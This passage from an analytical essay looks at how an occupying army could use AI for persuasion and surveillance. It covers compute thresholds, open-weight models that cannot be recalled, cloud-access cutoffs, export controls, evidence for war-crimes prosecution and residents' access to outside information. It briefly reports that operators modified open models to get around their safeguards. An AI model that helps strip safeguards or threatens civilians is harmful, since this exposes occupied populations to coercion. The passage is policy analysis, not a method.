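where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of word fragments it trained on. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model in the British persuasion trials, has about 8 billion such values and trained on about 15 trillion fragments. That gives 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, about one fourteenth of the threshold. Yet in those trials it could match a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, but a limit on computing power will miss many persuasive ones.

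### Models that nobody can switch off

Llama 3.1 8B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Its developer cannot take it back or see what users do with it. The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to US officials, operators behind the recent agent-run account networks had modified open Chinese models to get around safeguards. An army could do the same, and a government with its own AI industry could start from a domestic model.

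Developers' rules can still hinder an occupying army. The strongest models on company servers are better at long, complicated tasks than the models an army can download, so losing access to them could make a large campaign harder to run, though it would have little effect on ordinary persuasion.

Denying an army large-scale computing may have more effect on surveillance. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported that the unit had stored huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian calls on Microsoft's servers. This shows that a supplier can enforce its terms against an army. But the unit had reportedly moved its data before Microsoft acted, so the decision may have done little more than make it find another supplier.

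Export controls can also restrict surveillance more easily than persuasion. They can make it harder for a state to get the advanced chips, cameras and facial-recognition systems that help it track millions of people, but they can hardly keep a language model that fits on a laptop out of an occupied town. Since personal data seems to help an occupier more with threats than with arguments, governments would probably do better to focus on controlling surveillance equipment.

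### Evidence for courts and access for residents

Social media companies can remove accounts that pose as residents from their own platforms, but not from an app that the occupier controls. If the accounts stay up, outsiders can at least record them. The Lieber Institute's *Propaganda in Armed Conflict* reports that government statements and information campaigns helped to secure arrest warrants over the war in Ukraine. Propaganda can itself be a crime when it incites genocide or forms part of persecution. More often, it helps prosecutors show that officials knew about a policy or intended its results.

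Just Security notes that investigators can now reconstruct events from satellite images, location data and the metadata of social media posts. An AI system's threat might leave better evidence than a soldier's spoken threat, because it is written and the system may log it. But the occupier holds that log, and a screenshot is easy to fake. A resident who keeps the message also risks soldiers finding it at a checkpoint. Prosecution usually comes years later, if suspects ever leave their government's protection, but it can still deter some officials and contractors who hope to travel or work abroad.

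Access to outside information would help residents sooner. ARTICLE 19's *Clearing the Fog of War* (2024) argues that compliance with the laws of war depends on the free flow of information. Article 25 of the Geneva Convention protects part of that flow by entitling everyone in occupied territory to exchange personal news with relatives anywhere. According to Just Security, the Red Cross's updated commentary says civilians can best do this today if they have the widest possible choice of channels, including phones, email and social media. That gives residents a legal argument against blocking every foreign messaging app.

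The argument is limited because Article 25 covers "strictly personal" news, not politics. If circumstances force an occupier to restrict family letters, it may limit each person to one standard form a month, with 25 freely chosen words. Other governments can do more by paying for VPNs, satellite channels and exiled newsrooms. This help is most useful before the occupier finishes closing the network. It must include ways for people to hide what they read, because an occupier that cannot block a channel can still arrest people for using it.
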